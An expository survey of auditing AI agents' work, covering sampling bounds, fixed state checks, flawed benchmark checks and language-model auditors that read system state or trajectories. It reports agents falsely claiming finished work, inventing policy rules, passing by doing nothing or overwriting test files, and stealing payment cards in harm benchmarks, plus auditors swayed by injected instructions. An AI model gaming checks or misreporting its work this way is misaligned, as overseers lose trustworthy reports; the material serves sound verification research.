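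(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, an auditor that checks 3,000 random records and finds no errors can put the error rate below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The exact minimum is 2,995 records. The confidence level means that if the true error rate were 0.1 per cent or higher, a sample of this size would contain no errors at most 5 per cent of the time.

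| Random records checked, all sound | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors that could remain in a million records |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The size of the database has little effect on the limit a sample can place on the error rate, unless the sample is a large part of the database. A sample of 3,000 records with no errors supports an upper limit of 0.1 per cent whether the database holds a million records or a hundred million, although in the larger database that limit allows for up to 100,000 errors.

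One bad record in a sample of 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16 per cent. A sample with one bad record would need about 4,750 records to support a limit of 0.1 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad record it reads. If it recognises only 80 per cent of them, it needs 3,750 clean records instead of 3,000. Records it could not read do not count as clean.

The sample must also be random. The newest 3,000 records are a poor guide to older ones. Wu's nightly analysis had a similar problem, because its fixed window drew nearly all its citations from a single month. Choosing 30 days at random and checking 100 records from each also gives 3,000 records, but if faults tend to affect a whole day's records, that sample gives little more information than 30 independent checks, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent.

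Sampling is a poor way to find a rare fault. If an agent corrupts one record in a million, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. An auditor checking an agent's work should therefore read every record the agent was supposed to change, and any others that a change log links to the run. It can sample the rest.

### Load, privacy and wide access

Frequent audits can slow the system down. According to Jain and colleagues, a search of kernel memory takes from tens of milliseconds to several minutes, so most tools search only at intervals. One tool needs 50 milliseconds per scan and keeps its overhead at 1 per cent by scanning every five seconds. At that interval, a change that lasts one second has about a one-in-five chance of coinciding with a scan. Scanning twice as often would roughly double both the chance and the overhead.

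An auditor that can make changes may damage the state it is checking. Wu built an engine that compared the declared jobs with the real crontab and could also correct any differences. A bug in that process produced a duplicate crontab entry, which kept coming back until Wu stopped the audit from making changes. The system now has a rule that audits are read-only.

Read-only access keeps an auditing agent from damaging the system but still exposes private data. A copy of a machine's memory can include passwords and customers' messages. Even a small query can reveal something private. Jain and colleagues give the example of Patagonix, a security tool that looked up a fingerprint of each program in an outside database, which disclosed what programs the machine was running.

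Wide access also exposes the auditor to attack. Garfinkel and Rosenblum treat everything an auditor reads from a monitored machine as "tainted", because malformed data could exploit a bug in the auditor itself. They recommend isolating the auditor from the hypervisor, so that an attacker who takes over the auditor does not also control the hypervisor.

Language-model auditors have a similar weakness, because they could follow instructions written in a customer's free-text request. If an auditor can read every customer's records and send messages, a malicious request might lead it to leak the records.

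Narrower permissions reduce these risks. To check the quiet-room request, an auditor needs the booking reference and the `special_requests` field, but not the customer's card number. Each restriction also limits what the auditor can see, so the auditor's verdict should list the records and fields it could not read.

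## Fixed checks that compare state with what it should be

A fixed check is a short program that an auditor runs to test whether one part of a system's state matches what someone decided in advance it should be. It takes almost no compute and always returns the same verdict on the same state. *VReAct* (2026), a design for building such checks into AI agents, warns that a repeatable check can still be wrong, because it passes any state that is wrong in a way the check's author did not specify.

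Exact comparison can catch errors that are hard to see. In an example from *OpenComputer* (2026), an agent had to fill two neighbouring spreadsheet cells but typed everything into one. The sheet looked almost right on screen, but a program that read the cells could easily detect the mistake.

Fixed checks take four main forms, which differ in where the expectation comes from.

| Form | Source of the expectation | Example |
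|---|---|---|
| Expected end state | Someone works out the correct result beforehand | The booking contains the quiet-room request |
| Difference before and after | A list of the changes that the task allows | One file is gone, another has a new tag, and nothing else has changed |
| Rule that must always hold | A property of any sound state | Total credits equal total debits |
| Declared configuration | The system's own list of what should be running | Every registered job has a line in the crontab |

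### Expected end states in ThinkingBox

ThinkingBox, the test environment behind the quiet-room example, compares an agent's final records with a correct version. The comparison is informative only if nothing except the agent could have changed those records. Microsoft therefore controls the whole run:

1. The software loads the task, which includes the starting records, the customer's request and the tools the agent may use. In the quiet-room task, the booking has no special requests at first, and the customer's support ticket is still open.
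2. A program called the session proxy starts fresh copies of the tool servers and gives them the starting records. Each attempt has its own session, so one run cannot affect another.
3. The agent talks to a simulated customer, played by a second language model, who gives the booking reference only when asked. The agent can change records only through its permitted tools.
4. When the conversation ends, the evaluator collects the final records through a tool that the agent never sees. Two more hidden tools set up the session and close it.
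5. Test code compares the records with the expected ones. In the quiet-room task, it compares a hash of the final database with a hash of the correct one. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data changes it.
6. The proxy shuts down the session, even if the run failed.

Because the hash covers the complete result, a run fails if the requested change is missing or if the agent altered an unrelated booking. A mismatch does not show which record is wrong, so ThinkingBox can also test named fields. A task may have several checks, and the agent must pass them all. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) score each check as one or zero and multiply the results, so a single failed check makes the product zero.

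The checks accept any sequence of actions that produces the right result. A test that required four tool calls in a set order would reject an agent that sensibly opened the support ticket first. According to Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox*, a guide to running the environment, the results list infrastructure failures separately, so a server crash does not count against the agent.

In August 2026, Microsoft published results for 12 models that each attempted 507 business tasks 20 times. GPT-5.4 scored best, passing 65 per cent of its attempts. It passed at least once on 91 per cent of tasks but passed all 20 attempts on only 25 per cent.

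GPT-5.4's successes were unevenly spread across tasks. It passed all twenty attempts on 128 tasks, none on 45, and some on the other 334. If it had had the same 65 per cent chance of passing on every attempt, it would have passed all twenty on only about 0.02 per cent of tasks. Because its results were mixed on so many tasks, a single clean audit is weak evidence that an agent will get the same job right next time.

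The twelve models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and a later revision by Li and colleagues added newer ones. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5 per cent of single attempts, about the same as GPT-5.4, but passed all twenty attempts on 47.5 per cent of tasks. GPT-6 Astra, though newer than GPT-5.4, passed only 58.3 per cent of single attempts.

| Main problem in failed runs | August 2026 results | Later revision |
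|---|---|---|
| A tool error or failed lookup, with no effective recovery | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| A change to the wrong record, or a wrong change to the right one | 12.1% | 10.3% |
| An incomplete, contradictory or premature reply | 7.9% | 7.0% |
| No attempt at the required change | 2.5% | 2.9% |

These shares are averages across models. Each failed run has one label, based on its trajectory, and Li and colleagues treat the labels as descriptions of the failures, not as their causes. The first category, which includes agents that carried on as if a failed action had worked, accounted for more than 96 per cent of the failures of both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

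### Before-and-after differences in Agent-Diff

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) specify the allowed changes for each task rather than a complete end state. They built replicas of the workplace services Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Their software copies every table before and after a run, then lists the records that the agent added, deleted or modified.

In one task, the agent must find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled one and tag the other. The check has two assertions, one for the deletion and one for the tag. A "closed-world" rule then allows other differences only in fields listed as harmless, such as the time of the last update. If anything else has changed, the agent scores zero on the task, so one that satisfies eight of ten assertions but also deletes an unrelated file gets no credit.

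A check that compares individual records and ignores certain fields takes more work to write than a single hash, but it shows which record caused a failure and doesn't raise false alarms over harmless differences. The list of ignored fields needs careful review, because the check will miss any damage to those fields. Of the nine models tested on 224 tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, fully completing 76 per cent, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, completing 29 per cent.

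A benchmark's designers know the right answer before the run, but a company handling real requests usually does not. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system for applications that approve an outcome before the agent acts. Before the application makes the agent's changes permanent, EffectMatch compares them with the approved changes.

A smaller-scale approach attaches a check to each action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes checks that return "true", "false" or "unknown", with "unknown" used when an update may not have appeared yet. Returning "false" in that case could lead the agent to repeat an action that had worked, such as issuing a refund.

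### Standing rules and declared configuration

Some checks do not depend on any particular task. The 827 checks in Wu's assistant enforce 90 rules that should hold at all times. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see how effective the rules were. The rules in force before each incident would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. With the rules added afterwards, the audit would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring.

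Like the unit tests' score, the zero partly reflects Wu's choice of incidents. But in 12 of the 15 cases, the rules missed the fault because nobody had thought to check for that kind. Standing rules are good at keeping known faults from returning, but they do little against new ones.

Comparing declared configuration with what is running catches a wider range of omissions, because it uses lists that people already maintain. After the incident in which nobody had scheduled the daily analysis, Wu built a "convergence engine" that checks registered jobs against the crontab, declared services against the operating system's service manager, and declared model providers against the assistant's actual fallback order. People can add a new job to the register without writing a new check for it. If nobody registers or schedules the job, the comparison won't detect the omission.

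Wu also wanted the engine to fix the differences it found, and introduced this in stages. At first the engine only raised alerts. Then it did a dry run, listing the changes it would make without making them. After a week with no differences, it could make changes itself. These automatic changes produced the duplicate crontab entry that led Wu to make audits read-only. Wu attributes the duplicate to a combination of small details, including a job listed by its bare name and a mismatch between two formats. The engine apparently didn't recognise that the line was already there.

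Wu restricted the audit to dry runs. A mistake in the comparison then causes a false alarm, whereas the same mistake in an audit that can make repairs damages a working system, and does so again at the next run. An automatic repair can also erase the evidence of how the difference arose. Real differences still need fixing, but a separate process can do that using the audit's findings.

### When the check is wrong

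A fixed check can contain mistakes, and these are easy to trust because the check gives consistent results. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used tests of AI agents and found that in seven, a passing result did not reliably mean the agent had done the task. They also found a similar flaw in CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills they were helping to improve.

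| Benchmark | Flaw in the check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, airline tasks | On impossible requests, an unchanged database counts as success | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer, software jobs | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | Tests vary the input values but not their shape or layout in memory | Scores are about 31 percentage points too high |
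| CVE-Bench | The word SLEEP in a database log counts as a successful attack | Scores are 32.5 percentage points too high |

The CVE-Bench flaw resembles that of the valve indicator at Three Mile Island. The log showed only that a query contained a command to pause the database, not that the database had paused. On tau-bench, an agent that did nothing outscored one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35 per cent.

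Zhu and colleagues recommend that a state comparison accept every valid end state, cover records that should not change as well as those that should, and be complex enough that a trivial change cannot pass. An easy first test is to run the check on an agent that does nothing.

The do-nothing problem persists in tau-bench's successor, tau2-bench. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested its official checks for 146 airline and banking tasks. For each task, they made near-misses by removing one step from the correct series of actions or slightly changing one value.

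- On 89 tasks, the check sorted every attempt correctly.
- On 33 tasks, it accepted at least one near-miss. It caught only 53 per cent of near-misses on an average task in this group.
- On 24 airline tasks, the correct response leaves the database unchanged, so doing nothing passes the comparison. On 23 of these, doing nothing earned full marks.

This affects Advani's measurements of false success, which used tau2-bench's verdicts. If an agent falsely told a customer that it had cancelled a flight when it should have refused, the run could still pass because the database was unchanged. Advani would then have counted the run as a real success, so the airline figure may be too low.

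Other benchmarks had checks that measured too little. One check in Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, compares five totals for a batch of transactions but ignores which customer each transaction belongs to. It gave full marks to a result that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

### Effects in places nobody checked

A check that looks in one place can fail when the same effect appears somewhere else. OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer, had checks that looked for particular elements in the code of live websites. By the time Zhu and colleagues tested it, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

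OSWorld's checks rejected good work, but the same weakness can also cause checks to miss harm. For example, a check for leaked documents that reads only an agent's outgoing email will pass an agent that shares a confidential file through a public web link. Agent-Diff's closed-world rule reduces this problem by covering every table in its replicas, but it misses anything outside them, such as a copy of private messages on the agent's own disk.

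Adding checks helps only in places someone thought to check, which is one argument for giving a language model tools to explore the system on its own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long tasks, recommends that a verification result state what the check examined and where. A reader can then tell whether the check looked for any leak or only for leaks by email.

### Correct results from forbidden procedures

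An agent can leave the right records and still have broken rules along the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this "corrupt success". Advani points out that no run can be both a corrupt success and a false success, because corrupt success requires a correct end state and false success requires an incorrect one.

Cao and colleagues ran three 2025 models on tau-bench's retail and airline tasks. GPT-5 then judged each transcript against the company's policy and the task's correct answer. To keep its credit for a correct end state, an agent had to meet six conditions:

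- its actions followed policy;
- its statements about policy were true;
- its claims about its own actions were true;
- it reported data accurately;
- it respected the customer's stated wishes;
- it answered the customer's direct questions.

| Model | Retail, correct end state | Retail, all conditions met | Airline, correct end state | Airline, all conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
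| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the model and domain, 27 to 78 per cent of apparent successes broke at least one condition. Counting procedure as well as end states also changed the models' ranking. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 went from ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking to well behind it.

Most of these cases are less serious than the name suggests. Only 24 to 35 per cent of the violations in the airline tasks were actions that broke policy. Many of the others were false or inaccurate statements to the customer, such as an invented rule or a wrong refund amount. All six conditions also carry equal weight, however minor the lapse.

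The researchers reviewed all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94 per cent, so the judge raised few false alarms. That review could not reveal violations the judge had missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and models tend to rate their own output leniently, which may explain part of its lead.

Requiring the agent to record each important step is one way to let a state check cover procedure. In a tau2-bench banking task, the agent must log that it has verified the customer's identity. Zhang and colleagues removed only the logging call and its result from a correct run, leaving the conversation in which the customer gave her date of birth. The official check rejected the edited run because the database no longer held a record of the verification. This method is limited because the agent writes the record itself and could log a verification it never carried out.

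### Checks that a model writes in advance

People write most fixed checks by hand, which is slow, and many real tasks have none. Veritas has a language model write the check before any agent attempts the task. The model sees the task and the starting environment, but no correct solution or official test.

Zhang and colleagues added three things to an ordinary coding agent. The first is a list of the evidence the check can read, with a rule that state outranks the transcript when both bear on a requirement. The second is a searchable library of 19,603 professional rules, for requirements that a task doesn't state. The third is a set of nine principles for writing checks, such as accepting correct work that differs in form from the expected solution.

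They compared the resulting verdicts with those of official checks, after removing tasks and attempts where the official verdict looked unreliable. Their measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of verdicts that match and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share that would match by chance, then:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

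A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance alone would match half the verdicts, matching 90 per cent gives a kappa of 0.8. A missing verdict counts as wrong. All results below use the same model, GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, customer service | 0.787 | 0.726 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 0.720 | 0.693 |
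| TB-Science, research tasks | 0.548 | 0.474 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 0.465 | 0.387 |

The last two rows are the fairer test, because the researchers had used tasks from the first two benchmarks while designing Veritas. Veritas's lead over other agents is less certain than the table suggests, because the researchers ran each configuration only once. When they reran one of the ordinary agents on tau2-bench, its score changed by 0.083, more than any lead in the table. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's coding agent did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks that produced enough checks to compare.

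The generated checks were mostly too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas rejected 97 per cent of attempts that did nothing and 89 per cent of incomplete or damaged ones, but it accepted only 45 per cent of the reference solutions. As an auditor, it would catch most bad work but also flag more than half of the good work. The official checks were more often too lenient.

Overly strict checks often result from guessing at an unstated detail. In one airline task, the customer wanted to use her full free baggage allowance. Without the Veritas additions, Claude Code assumed that basic economy included no free bags, so the check it wrote rejected a correct booking with one free bag. With the additions, Claude Code found a rule linking the allowance to membership status, and its new check accepted the booking.

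More information alone did not help. Removing the nine principles but keeping the evidence list and the rule library lowered the score on tau2-bench from 0.787 to 0.250, below the 0.563 that the same coding agent scored with no additions. The extra material had led the model to write more requirements, and correct work failed to meet them.

A model writing a check can avoid some guessing about the expected state by doing the task itself first. In a case from *VerifierBench* (2026), Claude Code carried out a product exchange in a practice environment and used the resulting state as its expected value. Its check accepted the correct attempts, while another agent's check rejected all nine because that agent never obtained a usable expected state. This method depends on the first attempt being correct. If the model makes the same mistake as the agent it later audits, the check will approve the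 mistake and reject the correct result.

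## Language-model auditors that inspect the state themselves

A state-reading verifier is a language model with read-only tools. Unlike a fixed check, it can choose what to inspect after seeing the task and the system, so it can audit jobs for which nobody has written a check. But each audit costs more than running a fixed check, and two audits of the same state can reach different verdicts.

### How VeriCUA reaches a verdict

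*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor for agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. The auditor starts after the agent has stopped and works in five steps.

1. The auditor inspects the environment to learn which apps the device has, where they keep their files and how their databases are organised.
2. It writes a list of requirements, meaning facts that must be true of the final state, and marks each as essential or optional. If the task is to save a note, the note's text is a requirement. The folder where the app usually keeps notes is only a place to look, so a note saved elsewhere can still pass.
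3. It chooses what to read. It has seventeen read commands, including ones that open a file, query a database or take a screenshot. Where possible, it checks each essential requirement in two different places.
4. It records its findings. Each one must cite a read that the surrounding software carried out, and the software rejects any finding that does not. The software also tags the evidence as "attested" if it is an observation of the state, or "asserted" if it is the agent's own claim or intention.
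5. Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict. One confirming read of stored data establishes a requirement, and two separate contradicting reads refute it. The run passes if the findings establish every essential requirement and fails if they refute any. Otherwise the auditor abstains.

Advani found that trajectory judges tend to be swayed by confident closing messages, and the tags guard against this. The auditor can use an agent's claim that it has finished to decide where to look, but not as proof that anything was done. The command that produced the evidence determines its tag, so the auditing model cannot choose it.

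The rules always give the same verdict on the same findings. But a model writes the requirements and interprets some of the readings, so a mistake in either can still lead to a wrong verdict.

In one test, an agent was supposed to record one video on a phone but recorded three. Both of Sun and colleagues' comparison methods passed the run. VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store, and its instructions define "one video" as exactly one new video. The software records the state of the phone's app storage before each run so that new files can be told from old ones.

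### VeriCUA's results on live systems

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with two simpler auditors. One was a judge that saw the instruction and the final screenshot. The other was a script that a model wrote for each task and ran once, with full access to the device but without first inspecting its apps. All three used Gemini 3 Flash, and each benchmark's own checks supplied the correct answers.

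Success is the positive class in these results, so a false positive is a failed run that the auditor passed, which an operator looking for faults would call a miss.

| Environment | Auditor | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Runs decided | Accuracy on decided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, phone apps | Screenshot judge | 78.4% | 15.4% | 100% | 78.4% |
| | Generated script | 82.4% | 16.9% | 100% | 82.4% |
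| | VeriCUA | 90.5% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld, desktop tasks | Screenshot judge | 73.4% | 27.9% | 100% | 73.4% |
| | Generated script | 75.9% | 25.9% | 100% | 75.9% |
| | VeriCUA | 79.5% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard, scientific software | Screenshot judge | 71.6% | 24.8% | 100% | 71.6% |
| | Generated script | 76.9% | 21.7% | 100% | 76.9% |
| | VeriCUA | 86.4% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

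The first accuracy column counts an abstention as a verdict of failure. This makes ScienceBoard look easier than it is, because only 24 per cent of its 169 runs succeeded. An auditor that marked every run as a failure would be 76 per cent accurate, which is about level with the generated script, above the screenshot judge and ten points below VeriCUA.

VeriCUA's caution leads it to reject more successful runs than the generated script does. On ScienceBoard, it passed 60 per cent of the successful runs, while the script passed 72.5 per cent. Among OSWorld's 361 runs, it passed 71 per cent of the successful ones, while the script passed 78 per cent. The AndroidWorld figures are harder to interpret because they seem to combine two sets of runs. The accuracy figures fit a set of 74 runs, and the false-positive rates fit the full set of 116.

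VeriCUA rejected about 80 per cent of the agent's false claims to have finished, more than either alternative did in each environment.

The comparison somewhat favours VeriCUA, because one rival was given only a single image and the other wrote its script without first exploring the system. A fairer test limited VeriCUA to the screen by removing its access to files and databases. On AndroidWorld, the share of runs it reached a verdict on then fell from 82 to 45 per cent, and the accuracy of those verdicts fell from 95.1 to 87.9 per cent. Both versions wrongly passed three of 41 failed runs. Every additional correct verdict in the full version relied on a file or an app's stored data.

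In these tests, the auditor and the agents it audited both ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Access to stored data still greatly improved the auditor's verdicts. This supports the idea that different evidence can help an auditor even when it uses the same model as the agent, although Sun and colleagues did not measure how often the two made the same mistake.

VeriCUA's advantage shrinks when it has only a recording of the run. On 715 recorded web tasks, it was 82.7 per cent accurate, compared with 81.3 per cent for the best of three simpler judges. In 23 per cent of those runs, VeriCUA could not decide from the recording, so it used a quick first impression formed before its search. On 1,019 recordings with human labels, a single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 89.7 per cent, while VeriCUA with Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.2 per cent.

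### The same judge with and without tools

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of access more directly by running the same model twice, first with only the trajectory and then with the trajectory and tools for inspecting the environment. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 runs. For the file, database and office tasks, they rebuilt the final state by replaying the agent's recorded actions.

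They scored each judge by F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Success is again the positive class, so the score falls if a judge passes failed work or rejects good work. The figures below are averages of three repetitions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task type | GPT-5 mini, without → with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 60.8 → 65.9 | 63.7 → 72.5 |
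| Deep web search | 68.4 → 75.7 | 62.9 → 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 |
| Postgres databases | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 |
| Word | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 |
| Excel | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 → 72.4 | 64.5 → 77.3 |

Tools helped both models on every type of task. The largest gains came on office documents, where a list of clicks shows little of how the finished slide looks. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 also beat every model that Shi and colleagues tested without them, including Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75.1, but GPT-5 mini did not.

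The database gains were small, and the database scores are worse than they look. The published error rates imply that 47 of the 100 database runs succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would score 64, compared with 67 for GPT-5 mini with tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 would be a poor auditor for either databases or files, because even with tools it passed 57 per cent of failed database runs and 49 per cent of failed file runs.

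On every type of task, more than three-quarters of DeepSeek-V3.2's remaining errors involved misreading a tool's output or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence, rather than failing to look. One task required the agent to move every file with duplicate content into a folder. The judge compared all the files and found that one copy of each pair was still in its original place. Under a strict reading of the instruction, the run had failed. The judge considered that reading but accepted the agent's looser one as "defensible".

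Tools can also make a judge worse. In a smaller test with four other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 when it could inspect the files. Allowing more rounds of inspection raised DeepSeek-V3.2's scores on the tasks tested, but extra reasoning effort did not reliably help either main model. Results for individual task types are imprecise. PowerPoint has only 42 runs, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools is 67 to 99.

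### What the trajectory and the state each miss

Because the judge with tools in AJ-Bench also had the trajectory, its results cannot show what the state reveals by itself. Setia and colleagues separated the two sources, and looked for harm instead of unfinished work. They kept the judge model, a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the definition of harm the same within each environment, and changed only the evidence:

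- the trajectory judge saw the task, the record of the agent's actions and its final message;
- the state reader had read-only tools and no access to the trajectory;
- the combined judge had both.

In the first of three environments, agents with command-line access to a file system stole data, logged keystrokes or damaged files. In the second, agents working in a web browser stole passwords and payment cards or altered the user's saved profile. The third, OS-Harm, contains recorded desktop runs in which users asked for harmful things, attackers hid instructions in material the agent read, or the agent made a damaging mistake.

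The table covers the 127 real harms on which both the trajectory judge and the state reader gave a verdict.

| Environment | Harms | Both caught it | State reader only | Trajectory judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| All | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The state reader caught 89 per cent of harms in the file system, compared with 68 per cent for the trajectory judge. In the browser it caught 95 per cent, compared with the trajectory judge's 23 per cent. On OS-Harm the state reader did slightly worse, catching 64 per cent to the trajectory judge's 67 per cent, a difference of two harms. Across all three, treating a run as harmful if either judge reported harm would catch 86 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the state reader alone and 60 per cent for the trajectory judge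 alone.

In most of the 33 harms that only the state reader caught, the trajectory looked routine. In one, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The trajectory showed that the agent had written a card, but only the stored profile showed that the user's own card was gone. The trajectory judge did poorly in the browser, where it caught none of the 12 cases of damage to the browser profile, while the state reader caught 11. Setia and colleagues point out that you can tell what a typed command does by reading it, unlike a click, which probably explains much of the judge's poor result.

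Eight of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge caught were on OS-Harm. In those runs, the harm was that the agent obeyed an instruction it should have refused, and it left the machine unchanged. Reading the final state cannot reveal an attempt or an intention. The other two harms were in the file system, and one of them may not have been a harm. In that case, the state reader judged that malicious entries in a network settings file were there before the agent started, and the evidence behind the label also indicates this.

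Of the 18 harms that both judges missed, 14 were on OS-Harm, three were in the file system and one was in the browser. Two of the file-system harms were the delayed effect and the deleted file with no baseline. The combined judge caught both, so some harms are visible only to an auditor that can compare the record with the state. The combined judge and the benchmark's own fixed check also missed the browser harm.

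Framing in the record also appeared to move the trajectory judge and not the state reader, but the difference was not statistically significant.

OS-Harm only partly separated the record from the state. Its "state" was a set of recorded screens and starting files rather than a live machine, and the trajectory judge received a description of the final screen. The human labels were also based on the trajectory, which should favour a judge that reads it. In the other two environments, Setia and colleagues built many of the attacks themselves and counted only harms that had changed the state, which favours the state reader.

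Fixed checks caught only 8 of the 44 file-system harms because Setia and colleagues had deliberately altered most of the attacks to avoid the folder, filename or format that each check looked for. The state reader found the stolen file wherever the agent had put it. A fixed check that compared the whole file system before and after the run, as Agent-Diff does with its databases, would probably have caught many of these harms too.

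The samples are small, at 45 file-system runs, 75 browser runs and 150 OS-Harm runs. Each environment had a single agent model, and each judge gave its verdict once, so nobody knows how much the verdicts would change if repeated. Scores can also vary widely with the sample of runs. The OS-Harm trajectory judge had an F1 of 0.65 on one half of the runs and 0.86 on the other. All three authors work at Truth Audit Labs, an Indian AI assurance organisation, and so have a commercial interest in showing that audits find what other methods miss. They have released their code and verdicts for others to check.

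### One judge with both sources or two separate judges

Setia and colleagues argue against giving one judge both the trajectory and the tools, because their combined judge investigated much less than the state reader. On the same 150 OS-Harm runs, with the same budget, the combined judge averaged 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 for the state reader. Counting only calls that gathered evidence, the averages were 7.4 and 18.5. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Their explanation is that a judge given an account of what happened stops investigating for itself.

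In one browser run, an agent stole a payment card in the most obvious way. The state reader and the fixed check both caught the theft, but the combined judge reported no harm, even though it had the same tools as the state reader.

However, a judge that sees the trajectory may need fewer calls because it knows where to look, so fewer calls don't necessarily mean worse work. The tools also differed slightly on OS-Harm, where the combined judge could fetch a step's reasoning, code and screen in one call. It caught 42 of the 61 harms there, three more than the state reader. The combined judge's reduced effort matters only if two separate judges do better, and the evidence for that is modest.

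| Environment | Harm if either separate judge reports it | Combined judge |
|---|---|---|
| File system | 41 of 44 | 40 of 44 |
| Browser | 21 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| OS-Harm | 47 of 61 | 42 of 61 |

The two methods differ by one harm in the file system and one in the browser, and Setia and colleagues do not rely on either difference. The file-system difference comes from a run on which the combined judge gave no verdict. Without that run, both methods caught 40 of 43 harms. The gap is larger only on OS-Harm. When the researchers repeated the test on half of OS-Harm with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the methods caught 25 and 23 of 30 harms.

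A combined judge can also do well if its design forces it to check one source against the other. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditor called Sauron that reads both the trajectory and the state through small, targeted queries. One part investigates and proposes claims. Another part fetches the source for each claim and checks that it supports the claim, without seeing the investigator's reasoning. Sauron can mark a requirement as met only on the basis of claims that passed this check.

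In one example, a personal assistant had to report a user's spending. The saved report gave an Amazon total of $1,147, but the account data the assistant had retrieved added up to $1,832.48. The report was in the final state and the account data was in the trajectory, so an auditor needed both to find the error.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs, each consisting of a sound run and a copy with a planted fault. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron detected 97 per cent of the faults and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the sound runs. Gandalf, an existing auditor that inspects the state, detected 74 per cent of the faults and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the sound runs when the researchers also gave it the full trajectory.

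The gap was especially wide for silent write failures, where an agent's action appears to work but changes nothing. Sauron separated faulty from sound runs perfectly. Gandalf flagged sound runs more often than faulty ones, despite having both the trajectory and the state. This agrees with Setia's warning that giving a judge both sources is not enough.

Removing Sauron's access to the trajectory lowered its F1 from 0.96 to 0.81 with the same budget. Some of that loss was inevitable, because the requirements included points about procedure that the final state does not record. Giving the model the full trajectory up front, instead of having it send queries, raised F1 by only 0.01 and tripled the cost. Sanayei and colleagues did not test two separate judges, so their results do not show which arrangement is better. These figures come from personal-assistant runs by a single agent model, Claude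 Opus 4.8. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells evaluation services.

The procedure also mattered in Meta's *ARE* (2025), a platform for testing agents. A language model that received all of an agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt agreed with human labels on 72 per cent of 450 runs, and tended to pass too many. The researchers then had software compare each action that changed the state with an expected action, and used the same model only to judge flexible details such as an email's wording. Agreement rose to 98 per cent. This method works only where someone has specified the correct actions in advance.

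Keeping the verdicts separate lets an operator see when they conflict. A sensible compromise might be to have a judge commit to a verdict based on the state before it sees the trajectory, but none of these studies tried this.

### The price of a second verdict

On OS-Harm, the trajectory judge raised false alarms on 6 of 86 harmless runs. When a run counted as harmful if either judge reported harm, false alarms rose to 15. Adding the state reader caught six more harmful runs but raised nine more false alarms, so the two judges together were right on 118 of 147 runs, three fewer than the trajectory judge alone.

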